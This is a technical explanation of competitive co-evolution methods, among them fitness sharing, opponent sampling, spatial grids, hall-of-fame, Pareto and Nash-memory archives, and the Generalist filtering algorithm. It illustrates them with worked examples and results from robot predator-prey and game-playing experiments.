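| Agent | Opponents it beats | Number of wins | Shared fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | P and Q | 2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |
| B | P and Q | 2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |
| C | R | 1 | 1 |

C has the fewest wins but ties for first under fitness sharing. If a fourth agent also beat P and Q, A and B would each drop to 0.67 and C would lead.

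Each defeated opponent is worth one point, split equally among the agents that beat it, which helps keep rare abilities in the population. Suppose k of 80 agents play like C and the rest play like A. Each C then gets 1/k and each A gets 2/(80 − k), which are equal when k is about 27. Below that number, each C scores higher than each A and the Cs increase, whereas selection on the number of wins would eliminate them. An agent that beats all three opponents still scores highest, because it gets a share of every point.

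Fitness sharing doesn't cure disengagement, since the agents still tie if they all win or all lose. It also changes what the score means. In the table, A beats two thirds of the opponents and C beats one third, yet they have the same shared fitness. If the goal is to find the agent with the highest expected utility, the shared score can be used to choose parents, but the plain average should be used to choose the final agent. In *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001) similarly used shared fitness for selection, but chose the champions for their hall of fame by number of wins.

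A varied population may also consist entirely of poor individuals. Cartlidge gives the example of a population of coin-toss predictors in which half always guess heads and half always guess tails. Against a fair coin, each program is right about half the time, as a random guesser would be, but any opponent that detects its fixed guess can beat it every time. In his experiments, combining reduced virulence with methods that maintain diversity helped counteract both overspecialisation and this kind of stable mediocrity.

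### Choosing a small sample

If 80 agents each meet ten opponents, a generation takes 800 contests instead of 6,400, but the ten have to represent the rest. Rosin and Belew's shared sampling chooses them using results from the previous generation:

1. Take the opponent that beat the most agents.
2. Add the opponent that did best against the agents the first one didn't beat.
3. Continue in the same way, favouring opponents that beat agents the sample doesn't yet handle well, until the sample is large enough.

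Suppose there are six agents. Opponent W beat agents 1 to 4, X beat agents 1 to 3, and Y beat agents 5 and 6. The two opponents with the most wins are W and X, but neither beat agent 5 or 6. Shared sampling chooses W and Y, which together beat all six. The procedure is greedy, making the best choice at each step without reconsidering earlier ones, so it may miss a better combination. It also relies on results against the previous generation, which become less useful if the agents change quickly.

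Lubberts and Miikkulainen tested these techniques on neural networks that played Go on small boards. They measured how many generations the networks needed to beat gnugo, a freely available Go program.

| Techniques in use | Average generations to beat gnugo |
|---|---|
| Fitness sharing, shared sampling and hall of fame | 7 |
| All except the hall of fame | 12 |
| All except shared sampling | 20 |
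| All except fitness sharing | 29 |

Removing fitness sharing caused the longest delay, although every version eventually beat gnugo. The differences are large, but Lubberts and Miikkulainen don't give the number of runs or the spread of the results. They also concede that gnugo was apparently not designed for such small boards, so the experiment measures how quickly the networks reached a low standard and gives little evidence of how good they eventually became.

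A fixed opponent stops being useful once networks can beat it, because every network that does so looks equally good. In a separate comparison, networks trained only against gnugo took 18 generations to beat it and then hardly improved, while networks from a typical co-evolutionary run beat it after five generations and kept improving. To keep the two populations close in strength, Lubberts and Miikkulainen also gave the weaker side extra points at the start of each game, one at a time. This guards against disengagement more simply than changing the fitness formula, but it requires a game with a natural handicap.

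Benford and Lehre compared a version of Rosin and Belew's method with other algorithms on six small games, including tic-tac-toe and a form of Nim, in which players take counters from a pile. Rosin and Belew's method did best among the methods with two populations, excluding those that build new players from population statistics. But this version also used an archive and recombined the genes of two parents, so the comparison can't show how much its choice of opponents contributed.

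### Opponents that rank agents differently

The best-understood case for variety comes from the game in the section on goals, where the agent chooses x, the opponent chooses y, and the agent scores xy − αx − βy, which equals x(y − α) − βy. If an opponent's y is above α, a larger x scores higher. If y is below α, a smaller x scores higher, and if y equals α, every x scores the same. A population can therefore produce only three rankings of the agents, however many opponents it contains.

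As described earlier, opponents that all lie on the same side of α push x past its equilibrium value β. One opponent on each side is enough to correct this. Take α = β = 50, with opponents at y = 40 and y = 60:

| Agent's choice of x | Score against y = 40 | Score against y = 60 | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −2,400 | −2,600 | −2,600 |
| 50 | −2,500 | −2,500 | −2,500 |
| 60 | −2,600 | −2,400 | −2,600 |

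Against any two opponents on opposite sides of α, the agent at the equilibrium has the best worst-case score, because the score against one falls as x grows, the score against the other rises, and the two are equal at x = β.

Hevia Fajardo and Lehre (2024), in *Ranking diversity benefits coevolutionary algorithms*, proved that preserving this kind of variety makes the search efficient. One algorithm they analysed keeps diverse rankings in an archive. The other has no archive but maintains ranking diversity through a mechanism that Benford and Lehre describe as rewarding individuals that produce less common rankings of their opponents. Both solve this class of games in expected polynomial time, meaning the average time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size.

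It's less clear how far this carries over to games with many possible rankings. Ten agents can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, so almost every opponent might produce a different ranking, and rarity would then be a poor guide to usefulness. In Benford and Lehre's tests on the six games, the algorithm that rewards rare rankings did worse overall than the version of Rosin and Belew's method, though it also lacked that method's archive and recombination.

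### Why variety is not enough

Opponents drawn uniformly at random are as varied as possible, but they may be too weak to expose a mistake. Benford and Lehre proved this for a game called Reciprocal LeadingOnes, which has n rounds. In each round, the challenger chooses one of two problems and the responder answers it. The players swap roles only after a wrong answer, and whoever is the challenger after the last round loses. A perfect strategy must therefore include the right answer to both problems in every round.

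Suppose an agent makes a mistake in the first of 50 rounds and then plays perfectly. It becomes the challenger, but regains the role of responder as soon as its opponent makes a mistake. A random opponent answers each problem correctly half the time, so it will get all 49 remaining answers right, and win, only about once in 560 trillion games. In practice, the agent will never lose to a random opponent because of its first mistake, so selection can't correct that mistake.

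Benford and Lehre proved that if an evolutionary algorithm plays only random opponents and doesn't favour particular bits or positions, it almost certainly needs at least 2^(n/8) games to find a perfect strategy for a game of n rounds. For 400 rounds, that is about 10^15 games.

Co-evolution can learn the game backwards, starting with the last round. A wrong answer there loses immediately, so the right answers spread quickly. Once most opponents answer the last round correctly, a mistake in the round before it usually loses too, and so on back to the start. Benford and Lehre proved that one co-evolutionary algorithm very probably finds a perfect strategy within a number of games proportional to n² log³ n. The algorithm records how often each move occurs among the selected players and draws new players from those frequencies.

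The proof also requires challengers to vary. In rounds the population has already learned, they must keep choosing each of the two problems at least an eighth of the time. If they all chose the same problem, nothing would test the answers to the other, and the population could forget them. Benford and Lehre therefore added a step that nudges undecided frequencies back towards an even split. In a 50-round game, this reduced the average number of games needed from 106,000 to 55,300. In tic-tac-toe, the average fell from 648,000 to 313,000, but in the Nim game the reduction was only about 8%. The proof covers only a much weaker nudge than the experiments used.

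### Spreading the populations over a grid

Populations can also stay varied if each individual competes only with its neighbours. In the cellular automaton experiments described earlier, Pagie and Mitchell placed one rule and one starting row at each site of a 30 by 30 grid. They scored each rule on the rows at its own site and the eight around it, but scored each row only against the rule at its own site. At each site, one of the nine nearest rules then won a local contest and left a copy there, and the rows reproduced in the same way. A rule's descendants could therefore spread by only one site per generation. Since the grid wraps around at the edges, they needed at least 15 generations to reach every site, and other strategies could survive elsewhere in the meantime.

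Pagie and Mitchell also kept the rows from becoming too difficult. A row got no fitness if the rule classified it correctly. Otherwise, its fitness was the distance between its proportion of 1s and one half. A misclassified row with 60% 1s got 0.10, while one with 51% got 0.01. Like reduced virulence, this discourages unbeatable opponents, but someone must know in advance what makes a problem easy.

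Evolved rows did far better than random ones, but both set-ups used the grid, so this difference can't show whether the grid helped. An earlier study by Pagie and Paulien Hogeweg gives more direct evidence. Their model produced high-quality solutions, but when they continually shuffled the individuals around the grid, the populations could fall into oscillation. Pagie and Mitchell add that spatial populations sometimes end up very diverse but mediocre. *The role of speciation in spatial coevolutionary function approximation* (2007) gives two suggested reasons why a grid helps, lasting diversity and better targeting of weak points, but notes that researchers don't yet fully understand the process.

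Targeting weak points has a drawback, as a third version of Pagie and Mitchell's experiment showed. There, only the proportion of 1s in each row evolved, and the program generated a new random row with that proportion every generation, so rows could still become harder but could no longer evolve patterns that fooled particular rules. Only 23 of 100 runs found a high-quality strategy, down from 86. However, the best rules from those 23 runs classified an average of 80% of unbiased random rows correctly, compared with 76% for those from the original version's successful runs. It might help to begin with targeted opponents, to get past the mediocre strategies, and switch to more generic opponents later, but Pagie and Mitchell didn't test that combination.

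## Keeping past opponents in an archive

Even a varied population can't test an ability once every opponent that required it has disappeared from it. An archive avoids this problem by storing past individuals and bringing them back as opponents.

### The hall of fame

The simplest archive is the hall of fame, proposed by Rosin and Belew, which holds the best individual of every generation. Many evolutionary algorithms already copy their best individual into the next generation so that its genes survive. Rosin and Belew also wanted to save it because later generations may need it as a test. Members of the hall of fame only have to be available as opponents and don't need to reproduce.

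In the robot chase, the program would add each generation's best predator to one archive and its best prey to another. A new predator would then face archived prey, usually alongside current prey, and its fitness would be its average score against all the prey it faced.

Storing the champions takes very little memory, but playing against them can take a lot of computation. If 80 predators meet every stored prey in every generation, a run of 500 generations takes about 10 million contests for the predators alone. If each predator instead meets a random sample of ten, the total is 400,000. But as the archive grows, each champion appears in a smaller share of samples. At generation 500, a champion that is the only one to test some ability appears in just 2% of samples, and about four samples in five contain no champion from the last ten generations.

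A hall of fame favours historical progress because it averages each score over opponents from the history of the run. The predator described earlier did better than its parent against the current prey but worse against prey from the nine previous generations. Its average over all ten would be lower than its parent's, so selection would reject it.

However, this average weights each kind of opponent by how long it stayed on top. In the four-strategy game, suppose the best prey played B for 90 of the first 100 generations and C for the other ten. The specialist A averages 0.9 against this history, and the generalist G only 0.7. C would have to stay on top for another 29 generations before G scored higher than A. A hall of fame can therefore be slow to correct a bias. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment by Shi and colleagues, the populations kept cycling even with a hall of fame.

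### Robots trained against their ancestors

Nolfi and Floreano tested the hall of fame on simulated versions of the small wheeled robots described earlier. A predator with a camera chased a prey that was faster but could sense only nearby objects. A population of 100 predators and a population of 100 prey evolved for 100 generations. Each robot played ten contests, in which the predator scored 1 for a capture and the prey scored 1 for escaping.

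In the plain version, the ten opponents were the champions of the ten preceding generations, and in the hall-of-fame version they were drawn at random from the champions of all earlier generations. Both versions therefore took the same amount of computation, and the experiment compared a long memory with a short one rather than with none. Nolfi and Floreano ran each version ten times.

The plain runs cycled. Predators alternated between chasing the prey and lying in wait for it, and prey alternated between hiding near a wall and racing around. Their average performance in the master tournament didn't rise. With the hall of fame, it rose throughout the run and ended close to the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of strategy as in the plain runs, but kept them for longer, so evolution could refine them.

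Nolfi and Floreano then played the best robots from the two versions against each other. The hall-of-fame robots were harder to beat, but their advantage was smaller than expected from the master tournaments.

The result changed when the prey had a camera with a wide field of view. Plain co-evolution now also made progress, presumably because prey that could see a predator coming could improve by refining a strategy instead of switching to another. The hall of fame again produced a steeper rise in the master tournament, but its robots no longer came out ahead in the cross-test. Both groups of prey escaped from hall-of-fame predators more often than from plain ones, so the archive seems to have produced worse predators. Its effect on the prey depended on which predators they faced. Plain predators caught hall-of-fame prey more often than plain prey, while hall-of-fame predators caught plain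 prey more often.

There were only ten champions of each type, and results differed widely between runs, so this is better evidence that the archive didn't help than that it did harm. Simione and Nolfi later cited the study as showing that a hall of fame produces less effective robots, but this was true only when the prey had cameras.

Their claim that the method guarantees historical progress is too strong. Even in the best hall-of-fame run without prey cameras, the prey had two periods when they couldn't escape most of the predators from a few generations earlier.

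An agent with a good record against its ancestors may still do very badly against some new opponent. In a further test, Nolfi and Floreano took the best robots from these experiments, including the hall-of-fame runs, and evolved a new population against each one while it stayed fixed. Every time, this produced opponents that almost always beat the fixed robot. These opponents were probably narrow specialists, so they matter less if the goal is a high average score.

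### Why a longer memory might hurt

Nolfi and Floreano's explanation is that the pressure to beat current opponents fades. By generation 100, a random sample from their hall of fame included on average one champion from the last ten generations, whereas the plain version used all ten. If one side evolves a new strategy, the other is then under little pressure to counter it. They expected the problem to get worse in longer runs.

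Simione and Nolfi instead emphasise early convergence, arguing that evaluation against a growing number of old opponents makes populations settle too soon on a local optimum, and that the run then produces few qualitatively different opponents. The fading pressure may cause this, since little drives two sides to change when they hardly respond to each other.

A third explanation, which Simione and Nolfi take from Miconi, is overfitting. The agents become good at beating the opponents in one archive but generalise poorly to others. A master tournament can't detect this because its champions come from the same history. Overfitting would explain why the robots scored better in the master tournament but not in the cross-test.

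Fading pressure could produce the same results as overfitting, and the experiment didn't separate the two. If reserving half of each robot's contests for current opponents removed the disadvantage, fading pressure would be the more likely cause. Drawing the old champions from several independent runs would similarly test for overfitting.

Whatever the cause, the archive was more useful when the plain search cycled, as it did when the prey had no camera, because a long memory helped to prevent the cycling. When both sides could improve without an archive, adding one helped less and still had its disadvantages.

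### Storing opponents that reveal something

A hall of fame keeps individuals because they won, which doesn't necessarily make them good tests. De Jong points out that most archives in co-evolution have chosen their members this way, and that doing well against a sample of past champions doesn't guarantee progress.

Rosin had already described the covering competitive algorithm, an archive method that never regresses if memory is unlimited. It alternates between searching for an agent that beats every stored opponent and searching for an opponent that beats every stored agent, and it stores each one it finds. But it depends on some agent being able to beat everything the other side produces. If one agent can beat opponent P and another can beat opponent Q, but no agent can beat both, the search stalls once P and Q are both in the archive. De Jong notes that the dominance tournament has the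 same weakness when used as an archive.

His Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive avoids this by allowing several agents with different strengths to coexist. Its goal is the Pareto-optimal set of undominated agents. A separate search, which de Jong calls the generator, supplies new agents and opponents, and the archive decides which to keep:

- A new agent is useful if no stored agent dominates it and none has exactly the same results against all the stored opponents.
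- A new opponent is useful if it reveals that a new agent is useful when the stored opponents alone would not. It is also useful if it beats a new agent that no stored opponent can beat.
- The program deletes an agent when another agent dominates it. It never deletes an opponent.

In this example, the archive starts with opponents P and Q, and with agent 1, which beats only P.

| What arrives | What the program does | Agents kept | Opponents kept |
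|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2, which beats only Q | Accepts it, because neither agent dominates the other | 1 and 2 | P and Q |
| Agent 3, which beats P but not Q | Rejects it, because its results are the same as agent 1's | 1 and 2 | P and Q |
| Agent 3 again, with opponent R, which only agent 3 can beat | Accepts both, and deletes agent 1 because agent 3 now dominates it | 2 and 3 | P, Q and R |
| Agent 4, which beats P, Q and R | Accepts it and deletes the agents it dominates | 4 | P, Q and R |

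At the end, all three opponents lose to the only stored agent, so they no longer distinguish between stored agents, but the program keeps them anyway. If a fifth agent then beats some new opponent but loses to P, the archive can store it alongside agent 4 but can't replace agent 4 with it. Keeping the opponents is how the method avoids the loss in de Jong's example of the discarded opponent.

### Why the archive can't regress

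De Jong's definition of monotonic progress sets two conditions. If a single agent in the archive can beat a set of stored opponents, the archive must always keep an agent that can beat that whole set. Whenever the archive's agents change, it must also gain an agent that beats a set no single agent in it could beat before. When every contest ends in a clear win or loss, both conditions follow from the archive's rules.

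Suppose a stored agent beats a set of stored opponents. If the program later deletes this agent, some surviving agent must dominate it, meaning it does at least as well against every stored opponent. Since the program hasn't deleted any opponents, the survivor also beats the whole set.

To check the second condition, suppose that an older agent already beat every stored opponent that a newly accepted agent beats. If the older agent beat no others, the two agents have identical results, and if it did beat others, it dominates the new agent. The archive would have rejected the new agent in either case, so no older agent can have beaten all of those opponents.

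The guarantee covers only opponents that entered the archive. Suppose every predator so far can catch a stationary prey. Such a prey beats none of them and reveals no difference between them, so the program doesn't store it. A later predator that can't catch a stationary prey may then replace the others, unless the generator happens to supply a stationary prey at the same time. The predators would then have lost an ability, although this isn't regress by de Jong's definition.

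The proof does not apply if the same two robots can get different results in different episodes, because one lucky win can then make an agent look undominated.

### The price of never deleting an opponent

De Jong tested the archive on the problem described earlier, in which each agent and each opponent is a set of three numbers. They are compared only in the position where the opponent's number is highest, and the agent wins if its number there is at least as high. A population of opponents can easily end up testing just one position, and selection then does nothing to keep the agents' other two numbers high.

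In a harder version, the program rounded every number down to a multiple of 0.25 before each contest. A mutation could add at most 0.1, so an improvement often took several steps that had no visible effect. De Jong compared his archive with Delphi, an earlier method he had developed with Pollack. Delphi accepts a new individual only if it dominates one already in the population. It improved faster than the archive without rounding but failed with rounding, because it couldn't accept the intermediate steps. The archive made steady progress on both versions.

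The number of stored agents stayed small, but the number of stored opponents grew throughout the run. De Jong plotted progress by generation, which hides part of the added computation, since each generation takes more contests as the archive grows.

Deleting opponents that no longer distinguish between agents in the top few layers would shrink the archive, but it can cause forgetting. De Jong's counterexample, described earlier for two layers, extends to any number of layers n. It starts with n + 1 agents, each of which beats every opponent that the one below it beats, plus one more. After the program deletes the easiest opponent, n suitable arrivals are enough to push out every agent that could beat it.

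This shows that a layered archive can regress, but not that it usually will. De Jong reports that in a follow-up study, a layered archive kept improving on the rounded problem while its stores stayed small. Jaśkowski and Krawiec, in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, got a less encouraging result on a similar problem without rounding. They gave each method a budget of one million contests, ran it ten times, and recorded how many generations it completed:

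| Numbers per individual | De Jong's archive | 3 layers | 5 layers | 10 layers | Coordinate System Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 408 | 915 | 763 | 488 | 981 |
| 3 | 344 | 381 | 133 | 51 | 928 |
| 5 | 345 | 105 | 59 | 41 | 706 |

The layered archives needed less computation than de Jong's original archive and found better agents when each individual had two numbers, but the original found better agents than any of them when each had three. In that case, the three-layer archive completed slightly more generations than the original, while those with five and ten layers completed far fewer. Jaśkowski and Krawiec suggest, without having tested it, that the layers filled up with agents that didn't dominate one another, possibly because their program, unlike de Jong's, didn't combine the genes of two parents.

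The last column shows Jaśkowski and Krawiec's own method, which looks for opponents that test the same skill at different levels of difficulty. An agent that beats the hardest of these will also beat the easier ones, so there is less need to store them all. The method keeps roughly one opponent per skill, plus any others needed to preserve the differences between agents. Its archive stayed almost constant in size and produced the best agents by both of their measures. However, they give no guarantee against regress, and the problem suits the method unusually well because it consists of a few separate skills. They leave open whether many real problems have the same structure.

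### The Nash memory

If the goal is a Nash equilibrium, the archive has to store a mixture of strategies. *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution* (Ficici and Pollack, 2003) introduced the Nash memory for this purpose. Its set N contains the strategies in the current best mixture, each with its probability, and its set M contains strategies that used to be in N and may be needed again.

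1. The search proposes new strategies, and the program plays them against the mixture in N.
2. The program pools the strategies that beat the mixture with everything in N and M, and calculates the equilibrium of the game restricted to this pool.
3. Strategies that the equilibrium uses form the new N. The others go into M.
4. If M has a size limit and is over it, the program deletes some of its members.

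In rock-paper-scissors, suppose N starts with only rock. The search then finds paper, which beats rock, so N becomes paper and rock moves to M. Next the search finds scissors, which beats paper, and the program calculates the equilibrium of all three moves. N now contains all three with equal probabilities, and no strategy can beat this mixture on average.

If M had had no room, the program would have deleted rock when paper arrived. Scissors would then have replaced paper, rock would have replaced scissors, and the archive itself would have cycled.

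With unlimited memory, the mixture in N never gets worse as an approximation to the equilibrium, which Ficici and Pollack compare to a ratchet. De Jong notes that this guarantee fails if M has a size limit, because the program may delete a strategy needed in the mixture later. The Nash memory also avoids the hall of fame's bias towards opponents that stayed on top for long, since the probabilities depend on who beats whom, not on how many generations each strategy lasted.

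Ficici and Pollack compared the Nash memory with a hall of fame and a dominance tournament on a number game designed to contain intransitive loops, and it outperformed both. The original version works only for symmetric games, where both players choose from the same strategies. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended the method and its guarantee to games where the two sides differ, such as the robot chase. The extended version keeps a separate N and M for each side.

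The answer is still a mixture, so the user has to deploy several agents and choose between them at random. Picking only the most common agent in N would lose the protection the method was designed to provide.

### MaxSolve and the best average

De Jong's MaxSolve (2005) is an archive for maximising expected utility. As Simione and Nolfi describe it, the archive holds a limited number of agents and receives new agents and opponents in each round. The program discards duplicates and replaces the worst stored agents with the best new ones if the new ones score higher.

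Ranking agents by a single total score makes it easy to keep the archive small, but deleting agents removes the guarantee. Suppose agent A scores 1.0 against opponents of type P and 0.2 against type Q, while agent C scores 0.1 and 0.9. The program has found one P and three Qs, so A's total is 1.6 and C's is 2.8. If there is room for only one agent, the program deletes A. If it later finds two more Ps, A's total would be 3.6 and C's would be 3.0. A would then be the better agent, and an unlimited archive would still contain it, but here the search has to discover it again.

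Samothrakis, Lucas and Runarsson used a stricter version for Othello in 2013. A new agent entered the archive only if it beat every stored opponent, and it then replaced the oldest one. Simione and Nolfi report promising results, although the method suits only games without luck. It could also fail in games where strategies beat each other in a loop, such as rock-paper-scissors. An archive that held only one move would cycle forever, and one that held rock and paper would stall because no move beats both. Nolfi and Pagliuca later tested modified archives, called Archive* and Maxsolve*, against filtering on an equal budget.

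### What an archive can't supply

A guarantee against regress doesn't ensure that the search will find better agents. An archive can only accept or reject what the generator produces. If the generator never produces a useful newcomer, the archive never changes, and the guarantee still holds because an unchanged archive can't regress.

De Jong shows that his archive eventually reaches the true Pareto-optimal set if there are finitely many possible agents and opponents and the generator can produce every one of them. That condition is easy to meet, but it guarantees almost nothing about speed. In the 50-round question game from the last section, a perfect strategy needs 100 correct answers. A generator that guessed at random would satisfy the condition but would need about 10^30 attempts to get them all right.

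Jaśkowski and Krawiec's experiments show the same problem on a smaller scale. When each individual had five numbers, de Jong's archive made no substantial progress on an agent's lowest number within a million contests, although its guarantee applied throughout. The archive may have been accepting agents with new combinations of strengths, which its definition counts as progress even if every agent still has a serious weakness.

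An archive can make the generator more productive by supplying parents as well as opponents. The generator took a parent from the archive 10% of the time in de Jong's experiment and 50% of the time in Jaśkowski and Krawiec's. Neither experiment measured how much this helped.

The same limit applies when neural networks produce the newcomers. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* used the Parallel Nash Memory to train pairs of networks in which one generates artificial examples and the other classifies examples as real or artificial. The resulting mixtures were harder to exploit than those from standard training. But the method guarantees only a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, in which neither side can find an improvement with the computing effort available, so a longer or better search might still find one.

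The main choices are as follows:

| Archive | Goal | Guarantee against regress | Memory | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame | High average against past champions | None | One champion per generation on each side | Any, including games with luck |
| Covering competitive algorithm | An agent that beats every stored opponent | Yes, but it may stall | Unlimited | Games where one agent can beat everything |
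| Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive | Pareto-optimal set | Yes, for stored opponents | Opponents accumulate without limit | Win-or-lose games without luck |
| Layered version | Pareto-optimal set | None | Depends on how full the layers become | Win-or-lose games without luck |
| Coordinate System Archive | Pareto-optimal set | None given | Nearly constant in tests | Win-or-lose games with a few separate skills |
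| Nash memory | Nash equilibrium | Yes, if M is unlimited | N and M, doubled in the parallel version | Symmetric games, or asymmetric ones with the parallel version |
| MaxSolve | Highest expected utility | Only in the unlimited version | Fixed, in the limited version | Games where one total score is meaningful |

De Jong's Pareto archive would lose its guarantee in the robot chase, because luck affects the results and scores are graded. A hall of fame is the easiest to add, and reserving a fixed share of contests for current opponents would keep them from counting for less and less of the score as the archive grows. MaxSolve is closer to the goal of a high average, but each stored result should come from several episodes so that the archive doesn't choose which predator to keep based on one lucky capture.

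## Filtering out opportunistic agents

An archive protects old abilities by bringing back old opponents, whereas filtering needs only the current population. The program trains agents against some of the current opponents and withholds the rest as validation opponents. After training, it also plays the agents against the validation opponents and discards any agent whose gains don't carry over.

In a two-population search, filtering one population also determines which opponents the other will meet later. If the program discards a prey that can escape only a few particular predators, later predators won't waste time adapting to it. But that prey may be the only one that exposes a fault in an otherwise excellent predator, as with the discarded opponent in de Jong's example.

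In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two neural networks learned a territory-painting game by playing each other. After 8,000 episodes, one of them won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. By episode 12,000, that rate had fallen to 21.6%, while its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50%. The paper recommends regular tests against an outside opponent to monitor training. Filtering goes further by using the results to select which agents survive.

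### The Generalist algorithm, step by step

In an early version of the method, Simione and Nolfi (2017), in *Achieving Long-Term Progress in Competitive Co-Evolution*, combined varied opponents, a preference for agents that do well against difficult opponents, and the removal of agents that do badly against the rest of the current population. They reported progress for more than 50,000 generations. The fuller version, which appeared in a journal in 2021, is the Generalist algorithm. It keeps 80 predators and 80 prey, and only one side evolves at a time. When it is the predators' turn, one phase goes like this:

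1. The program sorts the 80 prey into ten groups of eight, according to which predators they do well against. The fittest prey in each group becomes a training opponent.
2. For each training opponent, the program picks the predator that scores highest against it. This gives ten agents to train.
3. For 100 generations, each agent produces one mutated copy per generation. The copy plays the ten training opponents and replaces its parent if it scores at least as well.
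4. The program plays the ten evolved predators against all 80 prey, ranks them together with the 80 original predators, and keeps the best 80 of the 90.

After five phases, or 500 generations, the two sides swap roles. Each mutation replaces 2% of a robot's genes, about 9 of its 442 numbers, with new random values.

To form the groups, the program describes each prey by its 80 scores, one against each predator. It joins prey with similar scores into 40 pairs, then joins the pairs into 20 groups of four and those into ten groups of eight. Two prey that move quite differently can therefore end up in the same group if they do well against the same predators. Because the groups are all the same size, a common type of prey still supplies more of the training opponents. A type with 40 members could fill five groups, while a type with two members has to share a group with other types and may not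 be chosen.

The ranking in step 4 gives extra weight to strong opponents by multiplying each score by the opponent's average fitness. Suppose one prey averages 0.8 and another 0.2. Predator X scores 0.3 against the strong prey and 0.9 against the weak one, while predator Y scores 0.6 and 0.4. X has the higher plain total (1.2 against 1.0), but Y has the higher weighted total (0.56 against 0.42), so Y ranks higher. The weighting helps preserve agents that can beat strong opponents. It also means the program no longer selects purely for expected utility, Simione and Nolfi's stated goal.

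### Which variants survive

Leaving the weighting out, suppose that all 80 existing predators score 0.40 against every prey, and that training produces two variants:

| Predator | Score against the 10 training opponents | Score against the other 70 | Average against all 80 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing predators | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | – |
| Variant 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.38 | Discard |
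| Variant 2 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.43 | Keep |

Variant 1 averages (10 × 0.60 + 70 × 0.35) / 80, or 0.38. It improved more in training, so a program that evaluated variants only against the training opponents would have selected it.

There are seven withheld opponents for every training opponent, so a loss of 0.03 against the withheld opponents cancels a gain of 0.20 in training. But the filter doesn't remove every opportunistic change. A variant that scored 0.60 against the training opponents and 0.38 against the others would average 0.41 and survive, even though it got worse against 70 of the 80 prey.

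The ranking also compares each variant with the whole population, while the definition of an opportunistic variation compares it with its parent. The program always removes ten of the 90 predators. If at least ten others averaged less than 0.38, variant 1 would survive despite being worse than its parent.

The filter can only test for abilities that some of the 80 opponents require. For example, in the earlier four-strategy game, it would protect the generalist G from the specialist A only while more than 30% of the opponents played C.

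### What the filter costs

If each pair of robots plays one episode, as Simione and Nolfi's appendix indicates, training takes 10 × 10 × 100 = 10,000 matches per phase. Playing the ten evolved agents against all 80 opponents takes another 800, so the filter adds 8% more matches.

The phase needs so few matches because the opponents don't change while it runs. The original predators have already played all 80 prey, and those results are still valid. If the prey had been evolving at the same time, the program would have had to play all 90 predators against the new prey, which takes 7,200 matches. Swapping roles doesn't require any new matches either, because each predator's score also gives the prey's.

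The larger problem may be wasted training. If all ten evolved agents rank at the bottom, the population is the same as before the phase, and the program has used 10,800 matches without improving it. Longer phases would give agents more time to improve, but also to specialise. Simione and Nolfi saw similar results in preliminary tests with 20 individuals on each side, but they didn't vary the number of training opponents, so there is little evidence about the best split.

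### The analogy with validation sets

The method borrows from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, such as photos marked as containing a balloon or not. Programmers usually fit several candidate programs to a training set of examples, choose between them using a validation set, and then measure the chosen program's quality on a separate test set. A candidate that has merely memorised its training examples will do badly on the validation set.

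Some co-evolutionary methods end a search by playing the most promising agents against more opponents before choosing one. Popovici compares validation to this step. The Generalist algorithm performs a similar step after every phase and continues the search from the agents that pass. Over 150,000 generations, it goes through 1,500 phases, 750 for each side.

This repetition makes the withheld opponents less independent than an ordinary validation set. The prey stay the same for five phases, so a prey withheld in one phase may be a training opponent in the next. By the end of the predators' turn, the program has also selected predators five times using results against all 80 prey. The survivors' scores against those prey are therefore likely to be biased upwards, as they would be with a reused test set.

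The withheld prey are also related to the training prey. Both evolved against the same line of predators, so they may share weaknesses that unrelated prey wouldn't have. Supervised learning usually has a limited supply of examples, but a co-evolutionary search can generate new opponents whenever there is enough computing time for the matches. Chong and colleagues used this ability in *Improving generalization performance in co-evolutionary learning* (2012), guiding co-evolution in Othello and the iterated prisoner's dilemma with small samples of test strategies. Their players generalised increasingly well, without the large swings in performance typical of ordinary co-evolution. Random test strategies are unrelated to the training opponents, but they have the weaknesses described earlier.

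### The experiment and its controls

Simione and Nolfi compared three versions of the search on the robot chase, with five runs of 150,000 generations for each:

- Standard is the full Generalist algorithm.
- Simplified still ranks agents against all 80 opponents, but it trains them on the ten opponents with the highest average fitness, without grouping, and it ranks them by their plain average.
- Vanilla withholds nothing. All 80 agents evolve, and each one plays all 80 opponents.

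The results described near the start, in which the final predators did much better against old prey than against new ones, come from the Standard runs. Similar comparisons at intervals of 10,000 generations make up Simione and Nolfi's measure of historical progress. For each generation of agents, they looked for the most recent earlier opponents against which those agents did significantly better than against their contemporaries. These are some of the results, in thousands of generations:

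| Generation of the agents | Standard predators | Standard prey | Simplified predators | Simplified prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 80 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 110 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 140 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 |

The first entry in the bottom row, for example, means that predators from generation 140,000 did significantly better against prey from generation 70,000 than against prey from generation 140,000. As with any comparison along a row of a master tournament, the columns for each population are evidence about its opponents.

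The next table uses the measure of global progress described earlier. Each entry gives the generation, in thousands, of the most recent ancestors that did significantly worse than the agents in question against the final opponents. A zero refers to the random robots of the first generation.

| Generation of the agents | Standard predators | Standard prey | Simplified predators | Simplified prey |
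|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 110 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 140 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 50 |

By this measure, progress in the Simplified runs lasted until generation 90,000 for predators and 110,000 for prey, compared with 80,000 and 120,000 in the Standard runs. The longer progress among Simplified predators doesn't mean that they were better, because each version's agents faced that version's own final opponents. If the final Standard prey were harder to catch, improvements among Standard predators may have been harder to detect.

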